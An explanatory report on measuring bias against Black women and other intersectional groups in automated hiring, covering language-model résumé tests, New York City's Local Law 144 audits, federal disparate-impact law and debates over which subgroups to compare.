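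*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers of Singapore's ethnic groups. It did not measure outcomes for Black women, but it found disparities by ethnicity and gender even though names had been removed. When models scored and shortlisted applicants, Chinese men had the best average rank of the eight groups, at 2.25, and Malay women the worst, at 6.64. Minority women were over-represented in the lowest ranks. When models compared résumés directly, Indian applicants did worst.

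Race can also matter without any added effect of sex. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black women averaged 6.80 and Black men 6.78, the lowest averages of any racial group. These ratings measure who might apply rather than whom an employer would select.

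### From a name test to an applicant pool

These experiments isolate the effect of a signal, usually a name, by keeping everything else equal. In a real pool, Black women's résumés may differ from other applicants' in ways that affect the ranking. Suppose a model adds 0.05 standard deviations to the score of any résumé with a Black woman's name, but penalises career gaps and part-time work, which lowers Black women's scores by 0.30 on average. A name test would show a small advantage for Black women. In the real pool they would score 0.25 lower on average, and if the employer interviewed 10% of the reference group, Black women's impact ratio would be about 0.63.

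The test would correctly measure the effect of the name but would not accurately predict who gets interviewed. Auditors need data on real applicants to calculate selection rates, and small groups are again a problem in those data.

Even a true top 10% of copied résumés differs from a real shortlist. In Wilson and Caliskan's four-group pool, each résumé appeared 80 times under different names. If a model ranked every copy of the best résumés above all the others, those copies would fill most of the places, split equally among the groups. Names could then change the outcome only for copies near the cut-off. Real applicants appear once each, so a small difference in score can decide whether a particular person gets an interview.

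A name test also needs a nameless résumé as a baseline, because comparing Black women only with white men would show no gap if having a name lowered both groups' scores equally. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included this baseline and found that some models scored résumés lower once they had a name, whatever race or sex it suggested. Gemini, for example, gave an underqualified résumé a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none.

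## What do published bias audits of hiring tools show, and what do they leave out?

Bias audits of automated hiring tools, which New York City has required employers to publish since July 2023, are the main public source of selection rates for real applicants. Researchers had found 116 of these audits by November 2024. Just over half reported an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one race or combination of race and sex, but none did so for sex alone. Most lacked demographic data on some applicants, and audits of scoring tools compared the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer used.

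### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

*Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, requires 23 impact ratios in three sets: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations of the two. Each set uses the category with the highest selection rate as its reference.

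The reference rate therefore differs between sets. A race's selection rate is an average of the rates for its men and women, so the highest of the 14 intersectional rates is at least as high as the highest rate for any race. A category with the same selection rate in both tables can have a lower ratio in the intersectional table.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. For example, if 5% of a pool is Black and 30% is female, and race and sex are independent, Black women make up 1.5% of the pool, so the auditor may leave out their ratio.

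The law sets no minimum for the ratios. It doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department has not defined statistical significance for these audits. It also bars auditors from inferring anyone's race or sex, so the ratios exclude applicants who don't disclose theirs.

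All 23 ratios compare selection rates, as demographic parity does. The law does not require data on which applicants were qualified, so an audit can comply without checking whether qualified Black women are as likely to be selected as other qualified applicants. The law also does not require audits to cover age or disability.

### The median as a cut-off

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor uses the selection rate of each category. For a tool that scores them, the auditor calculates each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. Apart from ties, the scoring rate is the same as the selection rate when the top k candidates are selected and k is half the sample.

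A tool can satisfy demographic parity there and fail it badly where an employer makes its decisions. Suppose an employer scores the pool of 200 and interviews the top 20:

| Group | In the pool | Above the median | Impact ratio at the median | In the top 20 | Impact ratio at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 40 | 1.00 | 12 | 1.00 |
| White women | 60 | 30 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Black men | 40 | 20 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.50 |
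| Black women | 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The ten highest-ranked Black women are all between 21st and 100th place. The city's audit would show perfect ratios by race, by sex and for every combination of the two. In a pool of 200, chance could explain the absence of Black women from the top 20, but the ratios would be the same if the pool and the number of interviews were a hundred times as large.

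The problem can also arise in less artificial rankings. If scores are normally distributed, a ratio of 0.80 near the median can fall to 0.50 when the employer selects 1% of the reference group.

The median gives employers who use the same tool but may set different thresholds a common point of comparison. Auditors also need far fewer applicants to detect a given ratio when half the pool counts as selected. These advantages justify reporting the median alongside other cut-offs, but not on its own. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic and recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

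### Two audits with the counts

The city's rule includes two example audits, with invented numbers in the format that employers must use. In one, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The table shows some of the categories and the number of applicants in each who scored above the median, calculated from the published rates.

| Category | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
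|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 50 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 34 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic applicants | 28 | 18 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 32 | 16 | 50% | 0.78 |
| Asian applicants | 24 | 10 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 12 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 12 | 6 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Asian men | 12 | 7 | 58.3% | 0.78 |
| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.33 |

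Black men, Black women and Black applicants overall all have a scoring rate of 50%, the same as the entire pool, so their representation ratio is 1. The impact ratio is 0.78 for Black applicants in the table by race, but 0.67 for both Black men and Black women in the intersectional table, only because the reference group changes from Hispanic applicants to Hispanic men. A reader who compared only the impact ratios might conclude that Black women were at a further disadvantage because they were women.

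The intersectional table shows that Asian women scored far below the pool's average, while Asian men scored above it. The broader categories hide this difference. Women as a whole pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.82, and Asian applicants fail with a ratio of 0.65 that combines men and women.

Small groups distort this audit too. The sample includes only four Pacific Islander men, and three of them scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above the median, in place of someone from another group, the reference rate would have been 100% and Black women's ratio would have dropped to 0.50. The option to exclude groups below 2% of the sample would not remove these four men, who make up 2.4%.

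About 6.6% of the time, a blind tool would put three or fewer of the 12 Asian women above the median. That figure is not corrected for comparing 14 groups. With groups this small, a blind tool would almost never give all 14 a ratio of 0.8 or more. The rule doesn't require auditors to report any of this.

#### Checking the arithmetic

The other illustrative audit covers a résumé-screening tool and about 2,600 applicants. Black women do better than the race total suggests. The tool selects 75 of 164 Black women and 95 of 226 Black men. Their ratios are 0.88 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 for all Black applicants.

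The only impact ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selects 7 of 17, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Because Native American women are less than 1% of the applicants, the auditor could leave out their ratio and publish an audit in which every category passes.

This example also contains an error in its figures for Hispanic applicants. The table by race shows 204 of 408 selected, or 50%, but the intersectional table shows 90 of 205 men (43.9%) and 82 of 190 women (43.2%). A race's rate cannot be higher than the rates for both its men and its women. Adding up the intersectional rows gives 172 of 395, or 43.5%, which lowers the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84 and moves them from the second-highest rate to the lowest. Every other race's figures add up correctly.

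Gerchick and colleagues found real audits in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Readers can check this in any published audit that gives the counts.

### What the published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no public list. The 116 audits they found come from 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or positions. The reports cover about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry survey.

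At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each audit's results by sex, by race and by the combination of the two as separate sets, and 23% of these sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from the results by sex alone. Women of some races may still have done much worse than men, because the rate for women averages over seven racial categories and can hide opposite gaps, as it did for the Asian men and women in the city's example.

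An earlier study makes the audits look better. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, collected 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. If each ratio had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 23 ratios would include at least one low ratio 61% of the time:

1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 0.61

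The ratios are not independent, and some audits omit categories, but the calculation shows why the share of ratios that are low can differ so much from the share of audits with at least one low ratio.

It is also unclear how many of the low ratios reflect real disadvantages. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, the low group and the comparison group both varied, with no clear trend. This mixture could come from chance or from tools that disadvantage different groups in different jobs.

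The charts in *Auditing the Audits* show ratios for each sex and each race, not for combinations such as Black women, but the open dataset published with the study includes intersectional results.

#### Different reference groups

Under the rule's definition, no impact ratio can be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference. Departing from the definition can be reasonable, since a tiny group's rate is an unstable reference, but it makes audits hard to compare. A group with a ratio of 0.85 against the largest group may have a ratio well below 0.8 against the group with the highest selection rate.

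The 2% option mostly affected Indigenous groups. Audits often gave no ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants or for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. In Wright and colleagues' collection, 20% of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

#### Whose data?

An audit posted by an employer may include little or no data on that employer's own applicants, because auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Those employers may be hiring for different positions. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data to the audit or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, so readers usually can't tell whether a ratio combines highly selective jobs with unselective ones.

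They also found what they call silent duplicates, which are apparently identical results published more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Counting these as separate audits would overstate the amount of evidence.

The law allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and the city has set no requirements for it. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could only measure chance. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

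Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits, this was true of most applicants. If applicants who disclose this information are selected at a different rate from those who don't, the published ratios can be wrong even in a very large sample.

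Gerchick and colleagues calculated how wrong they could be by assuming that every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question. The lowest possible selection rate assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the highest assumes that it selected all of them:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

In the city's résumé-screening example, the tool selected 75 of 164 Black women, and another 250 applicants had an unknown race or sex. Depending on how many of those 250 were Black women and how many of them were selected, Black women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 18% (75 ÷ 414) to 79% (325 ÷ 414). If the reference rate stays at 52.2%, their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.50, although the audit reports 0.88.

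By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. In the example, about 16 of the 250 would then be Black women, and the ratio would be between 0.80 and 0.97.

The auditor can narrow the wider range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows whom the tool selected. Suppose the tool selected 120 of the 250 applicants and rejected 130. At worst, all 130 rejected applicants are Black women, and at best, all 120 selected applicants are. Black women's ratio must be between 0.49 and 1.32. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report both the selection rates for people who did not disclose their race or sex and the range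 of possible ratios.

### Who publishes, and who checks

Published audits may not be typical of the tools in use. In Wright and colleagues' study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with the law and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job seekers from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit had broken the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools are exempt. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers could use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

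Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since a low ratio could encourage a discrimination lawsuit. A year of violations at the maximum fine of $1,500 a day would cost $547,500, but Wright and colleagues point out that a lawsuit could cost much more. If employers with low ratios are more likely to keep them private, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

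According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same material.

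Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

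A complaint-based system works poorly for rankings because a rejected applicant sees neither her own position nor the selection rates for other groups, and may not know that the employer used a tool at all. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Federal law in 2026

New York's law requires employers to publish ratios. Federal law, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, determines whether a disparity can make them liable. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Congress added a version of this rule to the statute in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can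 respond by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines apply Title VII unconstitutionally. It argued that the guidelines function as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, which pushes employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact should be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination.

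Its main example is a ranking from New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion and in what order. White firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results, partly to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results violated Title VII, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

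An employer determined to pass the four-fifths rule for all four intersectional groups in the pool of 200 would have to use quotas, which illustrates the government's concern. But the guidelines allow for small numbers, and they let an employer keep a test with an adverse impact if the employer shows that the test is valid for the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel would make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related, so only irrational or arbitrary ones could create liability. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and offer evidence of an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Under this reading, a low impact ratio for Black women would not be enough for liability if the ranking served a valid business purpose.

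Critics can point to the statute, under which a practice's legality depends on its effects and its relation to the job, and to *Griggs*, which held that good intentions do not excuse an unnecessary barrier. In a letter to EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, Democratic Representative Bobby Scott accused the agency of abandoning its legal mandate by no longer enforcing the ban on disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII has not changed.

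#### The Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Law360 reported that the plan was under White House review in October, and it does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. The law firm Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims without the guidelines, but employers who validate their tests would lose the protection the guidelines offer.

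A related proposal to end the guidelines' recordkeeping rules could matter more for audits. These rules are one reason employers ask applicants for their race and sex. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's review of the EEOC's agenda, lists the proposal, but according to DirectEmployers (2026), an association for federal contractors, the government approved an extension of the rules in June 2026 that runs until June 2029. If employers stopped collecting this information, auditors could not calculate selection rates for Black women or any other group, and New York's ban on inferred data would prevent them from using estimates instead.

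#### EEO-1 reports

In July 2026, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending EEO-1 reports, in which companies with at least 100 employees report how many workers they have in each job category by race and sex together. These reports can't be used to calculate selection rates because they count workers, not applicants. But they can show that a company employs few Black women in senior jobs even when its totals for women and for Black employees look unremarkable.

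In its proposed rule, the EEOC argues that requiring all large employers to classify workers by race, without any allegation of discrimination, may violate the Constitution. It also argues that the reports burden employers and may encourage them to discriminate to avoid its attention. The agency could still request records when investigating a particular complaint.

Opponents reply that individual complaints make it hard to see patterns across companies. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC has used the demographic data to set its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups say the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the sole Democratic commissioner, voted against the proposal and said it would weaken the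 agency's ability to protect workers. The public comment period ended on August 24.

Ending the EEO-1 reports could also complicate New York's audits, because Local Law 144 defines its race and sex categories by reference to that form. The law firm Littler reports that from July 2027 Colorado will require employers to submit the same kind of data, in the format in use on March 1, 2026, even if the federal requirement ends.

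### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers, may help determine whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for obtaining audits, even though the vendor often holds the data and controls the model.

The case against Workday began in 2023. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the plaintiffs' recent additions proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination law does not apply when the company screens out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that the unlawful conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters.

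The judge also allowed a claim to proceed that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure for adding it. The ruling determines which claims can continue, not whether Workday discriminated.

Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools consider only job qualifications, undergo rigorous testing for harm to protected groups and do not make hiring decisions. But a tool that ignores race and sex can still select some groups less often if a smaller share of their members meet a criterion such as unbroken employment.

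The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. To test for a disadvantage specific to Black women, the parties would need counts by race and sex together, at the cut-offs employers used.

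## Which subgroups should be compared, and is an equal rate the right aim?

An audit cannot usefully compare every subgroup, because each added attribute splits the same applicants into smaller groups. Someone has to choose which subgroups to compare, and selection rates alone are not enough to make that choice. Some critics also deny that equal rates across subgroups would make a selection fair.

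In the Workday case, for example, comparing Black women with other applicants would account only for race and sex, so it could miss a disadvantage specific to Black women over 40.

### How fast groups multiply

The number of groups depends on how many categories (c₁, c₂ and so on) each attribute has, and on whether the auditor also counts groups that leave some attributes open, such as all women:

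fully specified groups = c₁ × c₂ × …

all groups = (c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … − 1

The final 1 is the whole pool, which specifies no attribute. Two sexes and seven races give 14 fully specified groups and 23 groups in all, so New York's rule requires 23 impact ratios.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests a typical social survey might have 7 categories for race, 3 for sexual orientation, 6 for religion and 20 for country of origin. The table combines these categories with two sexes, for an employer that selects 1,000 of 10,000 applicants.

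| Attributes | Fully specified groups | All groups | Average applicants per fully specified group | Average selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and race | 14 | 23 | 714 | 71 |
| Adding sexual orientation | 42 | 95 | 238 | 24 |
| Adding religion | 252 | 671 | 40 | 4 |
| Adding country of origin | 5,040 | 14,111 | 2 | 0.2 |

Most groups are smaller than these averages because people are not spread evenly. Suppose each of ten independent yes-or-no attributes marks out a minority of 20%. Among 10,000 applicants, about 1,070 belong to none of the minorities and form the largest group. Of the 1,024 groups, 848 have an expected size below five. If the auditor requires at least 30 people per group, only about 56 groups remain. The audit leaves out nearly everyone who belongs to three or more of the minorities, which is about a third of the applicants.

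Intersectional groups are also small in real datasets. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, one training set of 4,522 census records contains 228 intersectional groups, which average 20 people each. Equal opportunity counts only people with the favourable outcome, about five in a typical group, so a different prediction for one of them can change the group's sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

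### Uncertainty and moral choice

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) distinguish making a system fair across intersecting groups from verifying that it is fair. They argue that verification is difficult because intersectional groups tend to be small, and that this raises both moral and statistical questions about method. They set out what a solution would need to achieve and sketch one that uses simple hypothesis tests.

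Whether the premise about size holds depends on the data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also uses a dataset of 25,000 records on public health coverage, with 71 groups that average 352 people. A large employer that compares only race and sex could also have groups of that size.

Shortfalls are hard to assess statistically in small groups. With only 20 Black women in the pool of 200, an auditor can neither establish a shortfall nor rule one out.

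The auditor therefore needs a default. If the auditor presumes equal treatment until a test shows otherwise, the smallest groups bear most of the risk of an undetected gap. If the employer must instead rule out a meaningful gap, it will fail the test for almost any small group, even if it selects people at random. The auditor can estimate how often each error would happen, but choosing a default also requires a moral judgment about which error is worse.

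More data would reduce the uncertainty but wouldn't show which groups matter. With about 350,000 people in each of two groups, a test would usually detect a difference between selection rates of 10% and 9.8%. But if the groups were applicants with short surnames and applicants with long ones, a statistically significant gap need not be morally important.

Ferrara and colleagues look for a principled way to decide from data how finely an auditor should divide groups. Their size-adaptive test can identify groups too small to provide evidence of unfairness, but an employer still owes the people in those groups fair treatment.

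### Kong's objections to equal rates

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) makes three objections to the common view that a system is intersectionally fair if a statistical measure, usually the selection rate, is about equal across subgroups.

Kong argues that intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine, rather than about combinations of attributes. Her example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial systems that classified faces by gender, with error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women and at most 0.3% for white men. Dividing the results by race and sex reveals the gap but not its causes. Kong attributes the gap to datasets made up mostly of white and male faces, the working conditions and biases of the people who assemble them, and development teams with few Black women.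 Equalising the error rates would leave those causes in place.

**Any limit on which subgroups to compare looks arbitrary.** Kong imagines a company where Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees have mostly succeeded, while few Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have. A hiring model trained on the company's records would learn to favor the first group. If auditors protect the second group and every other such combination, the groups keep splitting until each contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups. But if auditors count only groups large enough to measure, they may exclude groups that are small because of discrimination, which Kong calls another form of fairness gerrymandering.

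**Equal rates can preserve an unfair starting point.** Black people made up 1.1% of philosophy PhDs in a 2018 US survey, compared with 8.8% of all doctorates. Kong imagines a graduate programme with 30 white male applicants and three Black female applicants. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman, which reproduces the imbalance. She argues that the programme may need to admit two or all three of the Black women to counter the disadvantages they have faced.

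Kong proposes an alternative she calls strong fairness, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression. She uses "weak fairness" for removing bias from an algorithm after the fact. Under strong fairness, developers could redesign a tool that predicts reoffending so that it directs people to help with poverty or addiction instead of lengthening their sentences. Kong wants developers to work on such redesigns with defendants, prisoners, social workers and others affected.

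Kong offers questions to guide this work rather than a single method, so an auditor could not easily use strong fairness as a pass-or-fail standard. Kong also gives no formula for choosing between two places and three. If the programme kept 11 places and admitted two Black women and nine white men, white men's impact ratio would be 0.45. A US employer that deliberately did something similar would risk a discrimination claim from the white applicants.

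### Rates as evidence

Selection rates can be evidence of a problem even if they don't define fairness. Kong uses such evidence, including a 2017 comparison in which mortgage lenders rejected 18.4% of Black applicants and 8.8% of white applicants. She calls a more even distribution of outcomes desirable, but objects to the idea that fairness depends only on how an algorithm distributes them.

On this view, unequal rates are a reason to investigate causes, and Kong's questions about data and institutions can guide the investigation. Equal rates are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because opposing effects can cancel out and the rates leave out people who never applied. The philosophy programme could admit a third of each group without anyone asking why only three Black women applied. An auditor could investigate this by comparing the applicants with the graduates eligible to apply.

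The philosophy example is also too small to be strong evidence either way. Choosing 11 of the 33 applicants at random would leave out all three Black women 28% of the time.

Treating rates as evidence rather than as targets answers much of Kong's argument, but an auditor still has to decide which groups to collect evidence on. The rates can also become targets, because an employer who could be sued over a low ratio has a reason to aim for the ratio itself. The government makes this complaint about the four-fifths rule.

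### Weaker and different aims

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, extend the idea of the four-fifths rule to every combination of protected attributes. Their measure, differential fairness, is based on the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of the same outcome:

ε = natural logarithm of the largest ratio

An ε of zero means equal rates, and an impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. In the first section's example, white men had a selection rate of 11.25% and Black women 5%, so ε is 0.81. If the employer selects nobody from one group, ε is infinite unless the auditor adds a prior.

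They also propose a less demanding measure, which subtracts the ε of the original data from that of the algorithm, so an algorithm does badly only if it widens an existing gap. Suppose the ground-truth top 20 had 12 white men, 4 white women, 3 Black men and 1 Black woman, which gives an ε of 1.10. The first section's selection would then score −0.29, an improvement, although Black women still get half their proportional share. Kong's third objection applies more strongly here, because the baseline is the existing inequality.

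Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe another aim, derived from the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off group as well off as possible, even if some inequality remains. For selection rates at a fixed k, this leads back to demographic parity. The average of the group rates, weighted by group size, is fixed, so the lowest rate is highest when all the rates are equal, apart from rounding to whole people.

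For sensitivity, the two aims can differ. Suppose sensitivity is equal across groups, and the employer then replaces an unqualified white man with a qualified white man. White men's sensitivity rises and no other group's falls, so the worst-off group is no worse off, but the selection now fails equal opportunity.

### Ways of choosing groups

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a criterion that partly answers Kong's charge of arbitrariness. The groups should be defined by socially salient traits, such as race and gender, and membership should plausibly be a direct or indirect cause of inequality. The auditor should compare people with equal moral claims to the benefit. Equal opportunity, for example, compares only qualified people. Under this criterion, Asian men with West Coast degrees would probably not count as a separate group. But people can disagree about which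 groups are salient, and auditors still need a practical way to list them.

#### Legal categories

Auditors cannot easily adjust a legal list of protected categories to suit a result, and employers often already record those categories. But the list can omit people whom the law does not yet protect. Kong notes that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively recent.

The law may also recognise attributes without recognising their combinations. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues, 2020) cites Britain's Equality Act 2010, which has a section on discrimination based on a combination of two characteristics. The section never took effect because the government considered it "too complicated and burdensome for businesses".

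Official categories can also be too broad. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) examines "Asian Pacific Islander", a category that began in the late 1960s to unite disparate groups. It includes Japanese, Cambodian and Hmong people, who may have very different selection rates, so an average for Asian women could hide a low rate for Hmong women.

Some people fit none of the available categories. Kong describes airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female", and a non-binary traveller whom the scanner flags whichever is selected. An auditor cannot compare false alarms for non-binary people if the data do not identify them.

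#### Known disadvantage

An auditor can instead start with groups that have a documented history of discrimination, such as Black women in US employment. This gives a reason for the comparison before anyone sees the results, and keeps the number of tests small. But a new system may not repeat old patterns. One model in Bone and colleagues' tests favoured younger Black women but not older ones, so an auditor who checked only Black women as a whole might have missed the effect of age.

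#### Data-driven search

A search can find a badly treated group that nobody thought to name. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, show that this takes less data than the number of groups suggests. They compare each group's share of two samples, such as the people selected and the people rejected. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the largest true difference exceeds the largest observed one by no more than:

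margin = 4 × √[(2n + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2N]

Here n is the number of yes-or-no attributes and N is the size of the smaller sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, 10 attributes require about 19,000 people in each sample, and 20 attributes require about 35,000. Going from 10 to 20 attributes increases the number of groups from 59,048 to about 3.5 billion.

The guarantee covers every group, but it is weak for small ones. If a group makes up 2% of the applicants and the employer selects none of them, the group's share of applicants and its share of those selected differ by only about 2 points, well inside the margin. A search also cannot find groups defined by unrecorded attributes, or show why a gap matters.

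Wang and colleagues recommend using both knowledge of the setting and empirical checks to choose groups for training a model. They also recommend evaluating the model on as many known groups as possible. Yet of 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms, only seven had reported results for more than one kind of attribute.

#### Local knowledge

People who know a setting may choose attributes that a general list would omit. Mathioudakis and colleagues did this for university admissions in an unnamed country. They combined three levels of family income, two types of school (private, and public or subsidised) and two levels of regional development into 12 groups.

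Among students admitted to a university in 2017, average admission scores differed by more than 60 points between the most and least privileged groups, on a scale up to 850. In highly developed regions, private schooling was associated with a score about 35 points higher among high-income students, but only about 10 points higher among low-income students. A comparison by race and sex could have missed this interaction between schooling and income.

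Mathioudakis and colleagues then tested algorithms that trade off high scores against equal admission rates across the 12 groups. If all the students had applied to a single programme, equal rates would have lowered admitted students' average score by about 10 points if the programme admitted 5% of applicants, and by about 2.5 points if it admitted 50%. The researchers add that equal rates might not be the goal in practice, since partly reducing a large historical disparity could be enough.

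The data included gender, but the 12 groups were not divided by it, so the analysis could not detect a disadvantage specific to low-income women. It also covered only the 75,000 or so students admitted to a programme, out of about 120,000 applicants. More than 300,000 people had registered for the entrance tests, and many from poorer families may never have applied.

Some disadvantaged groups had almost no applicants to the most competitive programmes, and the algorithms ignored any group with fewer than three. Slightly larger groups could also fare badly, because the algorithms penalise the distance between each group's admission rate and the overall rate. If the overall rate is 5%, admitting one person from a group of nine gives that group a rate of 11.1%, which is further from 5% than zero is. At that overall rate, the penalty for any group of fewer than ten is smallest when the programme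 admits nobody from that group.
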